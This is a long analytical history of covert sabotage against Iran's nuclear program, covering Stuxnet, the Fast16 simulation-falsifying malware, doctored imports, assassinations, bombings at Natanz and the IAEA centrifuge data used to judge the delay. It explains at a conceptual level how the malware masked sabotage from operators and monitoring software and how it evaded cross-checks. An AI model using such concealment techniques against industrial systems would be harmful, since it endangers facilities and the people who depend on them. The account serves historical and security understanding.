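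The first attack lasted 15 minutes and commanded the converters to speed up to 1,410 turns a second. After a 27-day wait, a 50-minute attack commanded them to slow to 2 turns a second and then speed back up to 1,064. The two attacks kept alternating, and controllers linked to the same Windows computer carried them out almost simultaneously.

At 1,410 turns a second, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 meters per second, about the limit its aluminum can withstand. But the rotors may never have reached that speed. Albright and colleagues calculated that the converters sped them up by about 0.35 turns a second every second. In 15 minutes, a centrifuge that started at 1,007 turns a second would reach only about 1,324, and one that started at 1,064 would reach about 1,381. Accelerating to those speeds might still break a rotor by taking it through one of its natural bending frequencies. In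 the slowdown, the centrifuges may have lost fewer than 200 turns a second before the attack ended. Because the attackers had planned a different attack for a month later, Langner concluded that one attack was unlikely to destroy every centrifuge.

In Langner's analysis, the speed version of the worm paused the controller's normal program, including the part that updated the stored speeds, so any screen that took its data from the controller kept showing the last normal value. He disputes the many accounts that say this version, too, replayed 21 seconds of recorded readings. Symantec found that the worm also recorded earlier speeds and sent them to Siemens monitoring software during the attack. Either way, the operators would have seen normal speeds, but Langner points out that anyone who took off their ear protection in the hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up.

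The worm also turned off the converters' warnings and paused a routine that may have allowed a safe emergency shutdown. If an engineer used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program, the worm displayed a clean copy.

### How analysts matched the code to Natanz

Motor speed was the first good match between the code and Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. The code returned the motors to exactly the IR-1's intended speed, which an official had given Albright's institute in 2008, before the worm was publicly known. The match was suggestive but not conclusive, because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of converter, and international inspectors did not know which ones it had.

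The cascade layout was harder to explain as coincidence. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet Analysis and Symantec's Dossier Update* (2011) says that Langner linked the valve code to centrifuges in December 2010 and matched its data to IR-1 cascades in January 2011. The code divided 164 devices into 15 groups with the sizes in the table above. The same divisions appear on control-room screens in Iranian television footage of Natanz. McDonald and colleagues later found more matches in the complete valve version, which accepted module names from A21 to A28, a range that includes the known Natanz modules A24, A26 and A28. It also accepted centrifuge labels that fit the plant's arrangement of 43 columns and four rows.

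Together these details make another target very unlikely. They do not prove that an attack took place, and in 2011 the Langner Group said it did not know whether the valve code had ever run at Natanz.

### Why the damage was gradual

Langner argues that the valve version monitored pressure and centrifuge condition closely so that it could stop before the rising pressure solidified the gas. Solidification could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller, and Iranian engineers would probably have found the cause quickly. He thinks the attack was meant to weaken rotors, which would then fail early, often after the attack had ended and conditions really were normal. Since IR-1s broke often anyway, scattered failures would look like bad parts or poor assembly.

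Langner counted about 4,000 centrifuges operating in Iran in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. Destroying all the working ones at once would have been a setback, but Iran could have installed new ones and looked for the fault. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges in a 1981 earthquake and still built a bomb. An undetected fault could keep damaging the replacements while engineers wasted time on the wrong explanations and lost confidence in their work. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

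In an interview that Van Dine cites, former White House adviser Richard Clarke said the worm seemed to have been written or supervised by Washington lawyers who wanted to limit collateral damage. That is only his impression, but it may be another reason the worm checked its target so carefully.

The argument that Stuxnet was meant to cause gradual damage is weaker for the version that changed the centrifuges' speed. Albright's institute thought this version destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it attacked, which would be easy to notice. Langner still thinks the attackers were limiting the damage, because they left the cascade protection system working when they could have disabled it with a small piece of their existing valve code.

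### Why the attackers changed their method

Langner was surprised that the speed attack came after the valve attack, because it was much simpler. The newer version also spread in a way that made the worm easier to detect. The programmers left parts of the valve code in this version, which helped analysts identify the target. Symantec found that those parts couldn't run because a function was missing. The Langner Group doubted this in 2011, but by 2013 Langner agreed that they no longer ran.

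He attributes the change to a shift in who controlled the operation. He suggests that a small group of specialists in industrial equipment built the valve attack, and that a larger organization then took over, with its "center of gravity in Maryland," where the NSA is based. The operation had lost its direct route into the plant, so it needed a worm that could spread there on its own. He also thinks its leaders came to see the operation as a test of a new kind of weapon and worried less about discovery, which would at least show the world what the United States could do.

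Some of this account has support. McDonald and colleagues found that the two versions were built on software platforms different enough to suggest different developers. If the attackers had lost their route into the plant, that would explain why the new version spread by itself. But nothing in the code shows that they wanted to display their power or had stopped caring about secrecy, and Langner himself says he doesn't know whether they welcomed exposure.

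A simpler explanation, which McDonald and colleagues and Albright's institute both lean toward, is that the valve attack had not done enough damage. The attack was also fragile, since even a small change to the cascades could have made it useless. The timing may have been partly routine. The valve version was programmed to stop spreading on July 4, 2009, so the programmers needed a new version that summer if they wanted to keep infecting computers. They compiled the first known speed version on June 22. The deadline doesn't explain why they chose a new method, however.

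### What the attackers needed

Langner argues that an operation this complex could not have succeeded without tests on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges differently. That fits the officials' accounts of test centrifuges in the United States and Israel. Symantec estimated that the programming took five to ten core developers about six months, in addition to testers and managers. Its estimate does not cover the spying needed to learn the plant's layout, and Iran kept its controllers secret even from inspectors.

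The attackers needed previously unknown flaws mainly to spread Stuxnet through Windows computers. They took over the controllers using ordinary features of the Siemens equipment, which the company could not remove with a quick patch.

The attackers needed repeated access, so they infected some of the same Iranian companies more than once. Updates could pass from one infected computer to another inside an isolated network, but someone first had to carry each update in. The attackers could not remove the worm from a controller once it was installed. Iranian engineers would have had to reprogram the controller from a clean computer.

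## Sabotage by faulty parts, false calculations, killings and explosions

Stuxnet broke centrifuges by taking over the computers that ran them. Years before it was carried into Natanz, Western intelligence services were tampering with equipment Iran bought, and by 2005 someone had written another piece of malware, Fast16, that falsified calculations for a nuclear weapon. Killings, a burglary and bombs followed. There is good evidence of an American role in doctoring the equipment, but little or none of one in the later, violent methods until the United States joined Israel in bombing Iran in 2025.

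### Doctored imports

Iran could not buy centrifuge equipment openly, so it used front companies and middlemen and often could not tell who was really selling. *U.S. Working To Sabotage Iran Nuke Program*, a 2007 CBS News report by MacVicar, Velie and Guttman, described how American and allied agencies exploited this by having operatives, including former Russian nuclear scientists and Iranians living abroad, sell Iran parts with faults that were hard to detect. American agencies also made technical drawings useless by making small changes to them.

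The clearest case dates from April 2006, when Iran was first trying to enrich uranium at the Natanz pilot plant. Power supplies that regulated the centrifuges' current blew up and destroyed 50 machines, nearly a third of a full cascade. In January 2007, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said someone had "manipulated" the equipment.

Reports differ on who tampered with the power equipment. Sanger said in January 2009 that the United States had obtained equipment bound for Natanz and tampered with it, according to CBS News' *Bush Rejected Israeli Plea To Raid Iran*. In his newspaper article, which the blog Power Line quotes, he wrote only that "foreign intelligence services" had tinkered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey. Iran had reason to blame sabotage, since it was rushing and some of its failures were its own fault, and American officials had reason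 to take credit. But the two sides had little cause to agree with each other, which makes an accident less likely.

The evidence of an American role is firmer for a set of vacuum pumps. Centrifuge rotors spin in a near vacuum, which pumps maintain. In 2003 and 2004 international inspectors found pumps in Iran and Libya that looked perfect but did not work properly. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says the inspectors traced them from a German manufacturer, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, seven pumps that Pfeiffer sold to American national laboratories in 2000 ended up in the two countries, and one reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai.

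Albright pointed out in KUNC's *Inside The United States' Secret Sabotage Of Iran* (2011) that equipment from the laboratories could have carried listening or tracking devices that would reveal secret sites. The pumps' route therefore does not show whether all of them were meant for sabotage.

It is also unclear who delivered the pumps. In 2000 the CIA recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in Khan's network, who later brought in his father and brother. The New York Times reported that the family helped sabotage equipment bound for Iran and Libya. Albright's institute says it does not know whether the Tinners handled the pumps. It warns that people often exaggerate the family's role, sometimes with encouragement from the Tinners, who wanted to avoid prosecution in Switzerland. The American government intervened in the Swiss case too. The institute says it did so clumsily, exposing more of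 the operation and tipping Iran off about the sabotaged equipment.

Years later, an Iranian atomic official showed reporters modems and pumps that he said foreign enemies had altered (TheBlaze, *Senior Iranian nuclear official claims enemies tried to sabotage enrichment plant*, 2015). A display staged by the Iranian government is weaker evidence than an inspector's finding, but it shows how seriously Iran took the threat. A single bad pump gave Iran a reason to inspect all its pumps, and diplomats had told MacVicar and colleagues that making Iran suspect its parts could delay the program as effectively as altering them.

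The known physical damage was small, which fits the view of Sanger's sources that faulty parts had achieved little before Olympic Games. Israel's role in this sabotage is uncertain. When Bush turned down Israel's request for bombs in 2008, the White House offered to share more intelligence about American sabotage, which suggests that it had previously withheld some.

### How Fast16 falsified simulations

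Fast16 changed the numbers that engineers relied on when they designed a bomb, but broke no equipment. The first public analysis, *fast16* (2026) by the security company SentinelOne, came out in April 2026, more than twenty years after the programmers compiled the code. A copy had been on a public malware-scanning site since October 2017. Zero Day reports that SentinelOne researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019, tried for years to work out its purpose, and eventually used AI to do so.

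The main program was compiled on August 30, 2005, and its most important component, a driver called fast16.sys, on July 19 of that year, according to the dates recorded in the files. Programmers can forge such dates, but these are consistent with the driver's design, which doesn't run on Windows 7 or later.

The driver intercepted programs as Windows loaded them from disk. It looked for programs built with Intel's compiler, searched them for specific instruction sequences using 101 rules, and altered the matching code as it passed into memory. SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, and all were specialized tools for precise calculation. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions.

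They can also simulate an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of uranium. In a denser core, neutrons are more likely to hit another nucleus before they escape. If the core becomes dense enough, it goes supercritical, and each round of fission sets off a larger one. A country that cannot test a bomb has to calculate whether its design would compress the core enough.

Fast16 tampered with a simulation only if several conditions held. The user had to choose one of three mathematical models for high explosives (each program had its own three). A quantity that Symantec does not identify had to rise to five times its starting value. Then the density of the simulated material had to reach 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion. A car crash simulation on an infected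 computer would have given correct results.

At densities above 30 g/cm³, Fast16 reduced the pressures the program calculated. The reduction started at zero and grew with density, at a rate that depended on the software version. The last column below assumes that the growth was linear, as Symantec's description implies.

| Program | Density at which the reduction was complete (g/cm³) | Pressure reported there, as a share of the true value | Implied share at 33 g/cm³ |
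|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 73% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 85% |

A third routine was cruder. It cut results straight to 10 percent of their true value when an input lay between 30 and 65.

An earlier analysis gives Symantec's reading some independent support. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, written before anyone had confirmed the target, extracted numbers from the code, including 60, 48 and 19, but could not identify what they measured. 60 and 48 match densities in Symantec's list. If 19 is also a density, it is that of uncompressed uranium. Tungsten and gold have nearly the same density, so the number alone would not identify the material as uranium.

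### What the engineers would have seen

According to Zero Day, the false pressure values made it appear to engineers that their core had not become supercritical when it had. They might then have added explosives or reworked their equations to fix a fault that did not exist. Albright thinks the graphs would not have looked odd if the malware lowered the true values by only 1 to 5 percent.

The table suggests that a good engineer could have noticed the reduction under strong compression, unless the simulations barely went past 30 g/cm³. In LS-DYNA, the reduction passes 5 percent at about 31.5 g/cm³, and by 33 g/cm³ it ranges from 6 to 27 percent, depending on the version.

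When Symantec's researchers simulated compression to 33 g/cm³ on tampered software, the material compressed more than it should have. Pressure inside the metal resists compression, so a program that understates the pressure will overstate the compression. Engineers could therefore have seen a core that looked too dense alongside pressures that looked too low. Symantec leaves open whether they would have read this as success, failure or nonsense. Reading it as success might have been the most harmful, since it could have led them to build a bomb that would not work, but Albright strongly doubts that the false figures were ever used in real hardware.

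Somebody may have noticed. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the software, and the programmers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Perhaps the engineers blamed the new software for their strange results and went back to the old version, and the attackers found out and added rules for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

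Fast16 was built to defeat an obvious check, repeating the calculation on a second computer. The malware copied itself to other Windows machines through shared folders, using weak or default administrator passwords, so the second computer would probably give the same wrong answer. To catch Fast16, engineers would have needed a computer that had never shared a network with the infected ones. The malware spread only to addresses on the internal network and avoided machines where it found any of 18 security products. Stuxnet's later version had no such limits and escaped.

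### Who wrote Fast16, and against whom

The code contains no country's name. The case that Iran was the target starts with the uranium, the date and the software. Albright says publications show that Iranians were using both programs at the time, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day, which quotes him, goes further and says nuclear experts are certain. Costin Raiu, another security researcher, has "medium-high confidence" that the target was the Amad project, Iran's weapons effort of the early 2000s, according to *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

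SentinelOne also points to reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA for work that may have broken the 2015 nuclear deal. Those reports are poor evidence about 2005, because the studies that the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reviewed for such breaches are recent.

The date is puzzling because, by the American estimate, Iran had halted organized weapons work nearly two years before the programmers compiled this copy. If Iran was the target, they may have believed, as Albright does, that simulations were continuing. But the copy already contained rules for up to ten versions of the software, and Symantec thinks the attackers had tracked their target's updates for years, so they may have started while Amad was still running.

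The best clue to who wrote Fast16 comes from the NSA. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools it had stolen from the agency. One included a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a hacked computer, with advice on which to leave alone to avoid conflicts with other governments' hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on." The NSA therefore knew of Fast16 and apparently considered it friendly. This suggests that the United States or an ally wrote it, as Zero Day concludes, but does not establish which.

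SentinelOne says Fast16 preceded Stuxnet by at least five years, but it seems to be counting from the worm's later versions. Zero Day's chronology places the two at about the same time, with preparations for Stuxnet under way by November 2005 and a test in the United States in early 2006 that helped persuade Bush to approve it. The same partners could have run both operations. Officials have described the Stuxnet partnership to reporters, but the partnership behind Fast16 is inferred from the timing, the NSA's list and the similar method.

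### The killings of 2010 to 2012

Attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers in two years and wounded a fifth. The details below come from The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, and from Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*.

| Date | Victim | Work | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2010 | Masoud Ali Mohammadi | Physics professor | Remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle outside his home |
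| November 29, 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Expert on how neutrons travel through material | Bomb stuck to his car door by a passing motorcyclist |
| November 29, 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi (survived) | Specialist in separating isotopes | The same method, minutes later |
| July 23, 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer | Two gunmen on a motorcycle |
| January 11, 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Supervisor and equipment buyer at Natanz | Magnetic bomb on his car |

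The targets' importance to the program varied. Shahriari was among its most senior scientists, and Abbasi was one of the few Iranians who knew how to separate uranium isotopes. When Abbasi heard something being attached to his car, he jumped out and pulled his wife clear. He later ran Iran's atomic energy agency. Iran said Rezaeinejad had no part in the nuclear program, but a former UN inspector said he worked on the high-voltage switches that set off a warhead's explosives.

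Some counts include a fifth death, that of the scientist Ardeshir Hosseinpour in 2007. According to The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program*, some publications blamed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but both Iran and Mossad sources denied it, and Hosseinpour's sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The evidence is too weak to count his death as sabotage.

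The evidence for Israeli responsibility for the killings is strong, though unofficial. Open Magazine's *Assassination or War?* quotes the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's history of his country's assassinations. In Bergman's account, the Mossad chief Meir Dagan thought that finding and killing the key scientists was the most effective way to stop the program, and the most difficult. Bergman traces the idea to a 2003 strategy that also relied on sanctions, diplomacy and support for Iran's ethnic minorities. Iran executed one man for the first killing and called him a Mossad spy, but a verdict from an Iranian spy trial adds little evidence.

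It is less certain who carried out the attacks. According to Opinio Juris' *NBC* (2012), American officials told NBC News in February 2012 that the killers belonged to the People's Mujahedin, or MEK, an exiled opposition group, and that Israel financed, trained and armed them. The MEK called the charge false, and Israel's foreign ministry declined to comment. Mahvi, in *Assassination of Iranian Scientist and US Role*, objects that a second official in the same broadcast cautioned that there was no clear confirmation. The objection is fair to raise about the MEK's role, but it does not affect Bergman's evidence about the Mossad.

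The United States denied any role in these killings. After Roshan's death, the White House said the United States had "absolutely nothing to do" with it, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton denied American involvement in any act of violence inside Iran, VOA reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iranian Scientists and US Targeted Killings* noted that these denials were unusually emphatic and that American officials had been evasive after earlier attacks. Hayden later told Bergman that the killings were illegal, that the United States had no connection with them, and that the CIA would not have recommended them.

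Officials told NBC that the Obama administration knew about the campaign but took no part in it, according to The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations*. This is consistent with the denials, but it leaves open whether intelligence the Americans shared for other purposes helped the killers find their victims.

The partners were still working together on malware. In May 2012 Iran announced that it had found Flame, a program that stole data from government computers, and the Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had deployed it to prepare for further cyberattacks. Other incidents from these years cannot be attributed to anyone with confidence. An explosion at a missile test site in November 2011 killed more than thirty members of the Revolutionary Guard, including the general in charge of the missile program, but Iran called it an accident.

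### The archive and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

The Iran Primer lists no killings or explosions at nuclear sites between 2012, before serious negotiations began, and 2018. On January 31, 2018, a Mossad team broke into a warehouse in Tehran, cut through 32 safes with torches, and smuggled out about 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs on Iran's past weapons work. This operation is the easiest to attribute because Israel announced it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the documents on April 30, eight days before President Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal.

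The theft damaged nothing at Natanz, but it gave Israel an argument and a detailed picture of the program. The papers describe the Amad project, including a device that sets off a shell of explosives at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. Albright and Heinonen (2019), in *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, concluded from them that Iran had been developing and manufacturing the device, not just studying whether it could. Albright got the documents from Israeli officials (VOA, 2024), so he did his own analysis but relied on Israel's selection of evidence. The documents mostly concern the period before 2004 and do not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2018.

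Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the father of the weapons program, died on November 27, 2020, in an ambush on a road about 40 miles east of Tehran. Iranian authorities said the weapon was a remote-controlled machine gun that afterwards exploded, according to KSTP's *Iran atomic sites targeted by diplomacy, sabotage*. Such a weapon would have let the killers stay away from the scene, whereas earlier attackers had to ride up beside a moving car. Iran's foreign minister saw "serious indications of Israeli role." Most later accounts attribute the killing to Israel alone.

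### Explosions at Natanz and the attack at Karaj

In 2020 and 2021 the attackers used explosives to disrupt the production and operation of centrifuges. On July 2, 2020, a blast wrecked a plant at Natanz that assembled advanced IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges. Albright's institute examined satellite pictures and called the damage to the main hall significant and probably irreparable. The New York Times and the Washington Post reported that Israel had planted a bomb. Iran said it would rebuild the plant inside a nearby mountain.

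Iranian officials were less sure whom to suspect that summer, because explosions and fires were breaking out at many sites. The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran* says that Trump had reportedly given the CIA more freedom to carry out cyberattacks on Iran, and that an Iranian spokesman said the United States would be the prime suspect in any future cyberattack. But he denied that cyberattacks had caused the incidents. The reports of a planted bomb are also evidence against a cyberattack.

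The attack of April 11, 2021, struck the power supply of the underground halls. According to Zero Day, an IR-1 centrifuge has to slow down in stages, with pauses that let the rotor settle. If it loses power abruptly, the rotor shakes, scrapes against a casing a few millimeters away, and can fly apart. Emergency power would have kept the rotors turning after a simple power cut, so the attackers destroyed the main distribution system and the emergency system together. Abbasi, who had survived the bomb in 2010 and was now a senior member of Iran's parliament, called the design of the plot "very beautiful."

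Accounts of the damage differ. Iran at first reported none. Its atomic energy chief then admitted damage among Natanz's roughly 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, but not among its roughly 1,000 newer machines. The head of parliament's research center said that thousands of centrifuges had been destroyed. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, warned that metal dust from broken rotors could get into the pipes and break more centrifuges, so Iran might have to rebuild whole cascades. The spokesman for Iran's atomic agency fell into a hole some 20 feet deep while inspecting the site, which is slight evidence of serious structural damage.

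How the explosives got in is also disputed. The Iranian parliamentarian who spoke of thousands of centrifuges said that 300 pounds of explosives had arrived inside equipment returning from repair abroad. If so, the saboteurs used the old supply-chain method for a much cruder purpose. Bar (2021), in *Mossad recruited Iranian scientists to blow up key nuclear site*, relays a different report, in which Israeli agents approached a group of Iranian researchers who agreed to do the job. Both accounts could be partly true. There is more agreement about who was responsible, since both American and Israeli sources told reporters that it was the Mossad.

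In June 2021 a small drone attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran first said it had foiled the attack, then acknowledged damage and blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. The workshop contained four IAEA surveillance cameras. Inspectors later found one destroyed and another badly damaged, which reduced their ability to monitor centrifuge production.

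### From a shared secret to open war

The blackout at Natanz came days after the Biden administration opened indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the nuclear deal, and on the day the American defense secretary visited Israel. The White House said the United States was "not involved in any manner." Albright read the timing as a message that Israel would not support a return to the old agreement and was willing to wreck the talks.

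According to Sanger's sources, Washington had drawn Israel into Olympic Games partly to keep it from bombing Iran, and Obama had continued the operation partly to leave time for diplomacy. In April 2021 Israel was using sabotage in a way that put American diplomacy at risk. Israel no longer needed the NSA's laboratories or a stock of test centrifuges, because planting a bomb in the right room depended instead on people inside Iran, whom it had spent years recruiting.

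When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it killed nuclear scientists openly, in what it called Operation Narnia. Jewish World Review notes that earlier killings had always left Israel room to deny involvement. Israel also continued to use covert agents. ProPublica describes teams of commandos, recruited in Iran and neighboring countries and trained by Israel, who attacked Iranian defenses from inside the country. Some wanted revenge on the Iranian government, and others wanted money, medical care for relatives or a university place abroad. Agents like these prepared the way for airstrikes, which Stuxnet's planners had hoped to make unnecessary.

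The United States was again a partner, first in deceiving Iran and then in the bombing. Ynet's *Operation Narnia*, drawing on an investigation by the Washington Post and the television program Frontline, reports that the two governments staged a public rift to mislead Iran before the attack. This is a reason to be careful with earlier American denials. The April 2021 denial remains believable because the Biden administration had an obvious interest in the talks that the explosion endangered. Hayden's later statement supports the 2012 denials, though he had left the CIA before the killings began in 2010.

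By 2026 the United States and Israel no longer hid their attacks. Their joint strikes that year concentrated on sites linked to building a weapon and did little new damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins, according to satellite analysis by Albright's institute reported by The Jerusalem Post.

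## How much time the sabotage gained

Stuxnet is the easiest part of the covert campaign to assess, because UN inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months while the worm was active. Those counts don't measure any delay from a falsified bomb simulation or the loss of a senior scientist, so estimates of that delay are guesswork.

The inspectors recorded how many centrifuges Iran had installed, how many it was feeding with uranium hexafluoride, how much gas went in and how much low-enriched uranium came out. The first two counts show how far the plant had expanded and how much of it was in use. The ratio of product to feed is a rough test of how well the cascades ran. Albright and Walrond expected about one kilogram of 3.5 percent uranium for every ten kilograms of natural uranium. Dumping gas from a troubled cascade lowers the ratio.

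To convert these figures into a delay in months, an analyst has to compare them with what the plant would have done without sabotage, and different assumptions about that give very different estimates.

### The counts from 2008 to 2011

Most of the figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports, some as relayed by Albright and Shire (2009) and Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* and *The IAEA Report*. The last column is Albright and Walrond's calculation for the months before each count. It gives a range because they knew how many machines Iran was feeding only at the start and end of each period.

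| Count | Installed | Fed | Low-enriched uranium hexafluoride made since 2007 (kg) | SWU per fed machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | – | – | – | 0.43–0.47 |
| August 2008 | – | – | – | 0.69–0.80 |
| November 2008 | – | – | 839 | 0.69 |
| Early 2009 | about 5,400 | 3,936 | 1,010 | 0.52–0.55 |
| June 2009 | 7,052 | 4,920 | 1,339 | 0.49–0.62 |
| August 2009 | about 8,300 | 4,592 | – | 0.51–0.54 |
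| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 | 0.55–0.64 |
| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 | 0.88–0.92 |
| May 2010 | – | 3,936 | – | 0.90–0.92 |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 2,803 | 0.90–0.92 |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 | 0.78–0.99 |
| February 2011 | – | – | 3,606 | 0.75–0.81 |
| August 2011 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 | – | 0.74 |

In January 2010 Iran was feeding uranium into 23 percent fewer centrifuges than in June 2009, and it did not get back to the earlier level until about the end of 2010. Yet its monthly output of enriched uranium rose by about half in the period when the worm is supposed to have done the most damage. The best evidence is two full inventories that inspectors took at the plant. The first, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), found that Iran had made 1,808 kilograms by November 22, 2009, or about 80 a month over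 the previous year. The second, in the November edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), found 3,135 kilograms by October 17, 2010, or about 123 a month since the first.

The evidence for the winter when the centrifuges broke is weaker. Iran estimated that it made 257 kilograms between late November and late January. Inspectors could confirm only 159 kilograms in the product cylinders, and another 259 kilograms of mixed material was still inside the equipment.

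Albright and Walrond suggest that fewer machines made more because switching off the worst ones raised the average. In their account, the machines Iran kept running were mostly in the plant's older module and had always worked better. As Iran brought the damaged module back, the yield fell again, to one kilogram of product for every 13 of feed in the year to September 2011. Aging machines, poor manufacturing, or rotors that the worm had weakened without breaking could also explain that fall. Albright and Walrond say the data are too general to decide between these explanations.

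### How many centrifuges broke

Most of the trouble was in A26, the second of three modules. According to Albright and colleagues, A26 had 12 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the module's 18 cascades. In the older module, A24, 17 or 18 cascades were running throughout this period.

The institute's estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines probably rests on what inspectors saw leaving the building. It cannot come from subtracting one total from the next, because the number installed fell by only 82 that winter. Warrick reported in the Washington Post in early 2011 (*Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*) that cameras at the plant's doors recorded workers hauling out broken equipment over about six months. Two European diplomats with access to the IAEA's files told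 him that 900 to 1,000 machines had been removed. If their count includes ordinary failures, which could run to ten percent a year, more than 400 of those machines might have broken without sabotage.

Inspectors who examined the machines could not tell why they had failed. Iran said it was replacing centrifuges that had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues also considered bad manufacturing, but thought it odd that Iran would build its second module worse than its first, or that the faults would take so long to appear. In December 2010 they called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but said questions remained. Later accounts were more certain. Ten months later Albright and Walrond wrote without qualification that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen 2025) gives "over a thousand," citing the institute's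 preliminary report.

### Before or after the worm escaped?

Officials told Sanger that Obama learned in the summer of 2010 that the worm had escaped from Natanz and ordered the attacks to continue. Soon afterward, they said, a new version took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then enriching uranium. The institute, by contrast, puts the loss at about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines by early 2010, months before the worm became public.

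The totals of 9,000 and 5,000 centrifuges are easy to reconcile, since the first is roughly the number installed and the second the number in use. The dates are harder to reconcile, because Iran was feeding 24 cascades in May 2010, 23 in late August and 29 in November. It was not feeding 5,000 centrifuges at any of those counts, and the number being fed did not drop by 1,000 between them.

A drop of the right size did occur a year earlier. Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that the number of machines Iran was feeding fell by 984 from 4,920 between June and November 2009, which closely matches "nearly 1,000 of the 5,000". Sanger's sources most likely gave him a real figure but the wrong year. Even so, Iran had stopped feeding these machines, and some may have been intact.

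Sanger's sources could also have been describing a short stoppage between inspections, and he does say the loss was temporary. The attackers had infected Iranian companies again between March and May 2010, according to the institute's follow-up report (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*). Iran did have about 5,000 centrifuges running that May, including those spinning without uranium. But stopping 1,000 machines for a month would have reduced output by only about 30 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, in a quarter when Iran made about 370 kilograms. A stoppage that small could easily go unnoticed in the quarterly totals, and it would have gained very little time.

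The IAEA did record one complete halt. On November 16, 2010, Iran was feeding uranium into none of its cascades, but by November 22 it was feeding 28. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) wondered in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet caused the halt. Iran, which gave no reason, may instead have been clearing the worm out of its computers. A week without enrichment would again have reduced output by only about 30 kilograms.

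### Five years, two years or nothing

Published judgments of the delay range from years to none at all.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports Kaspersky's estimate, the highest, and the main findings of a skeptic, Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London. A Cato Institute article quotes another skeptic, the political scientist Jon Lindsay.

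| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Progress toward a weapon perhaps set back five years or more |
| Obama administration, according to Sanger | 18 months to two years |
| Institute for Science and International Security, February 2011 | Centrifuge program delayed and expansion slowed in 2010; growth of the uranium stock not delayed |
| Lindsay, 2013 | At best, a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment |
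| Barzashka, 2013 | No setback, though growth might have been faster |

Kaspersky's figure is hard to reconcile with any of the counts. The administration's estimate of 18 to 24 months is easier to understand, although Sanger does not say how officials arrived at it. Iran took about a year and a half to get back to feeding uranium into as many centrifuges as it had in June 2009, and the number installed hardly grew for nearly two years after November 2009. An official could honestly have based the estimate on either measure. But a bomb needs enriched uranium, and Iran was accumulating that faster than before. Sanger also found experts inside the government who doubted the estimate.

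Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She relied on the IAEA's physical inventories and on the plant's performance, which improved every year. This is good evidence against the claim that Stuxnet crippled Natanz but weaker evidence against the claim that it slowed the plant down, because performance could have improved every year and still improved less than it would have without the worm.

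Lindsay concluded more broadly that cyberattacks add only marginally to a strong state's power, but he allowed that the sabotage may have caused some delay. Cato supports his verdict by citing Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which rose almost tenfold from 2008 to 2013, to 8,271 kilograms. Most of that growth came after the attacks, so it is better evidence of Iran's recovery than of the damage.

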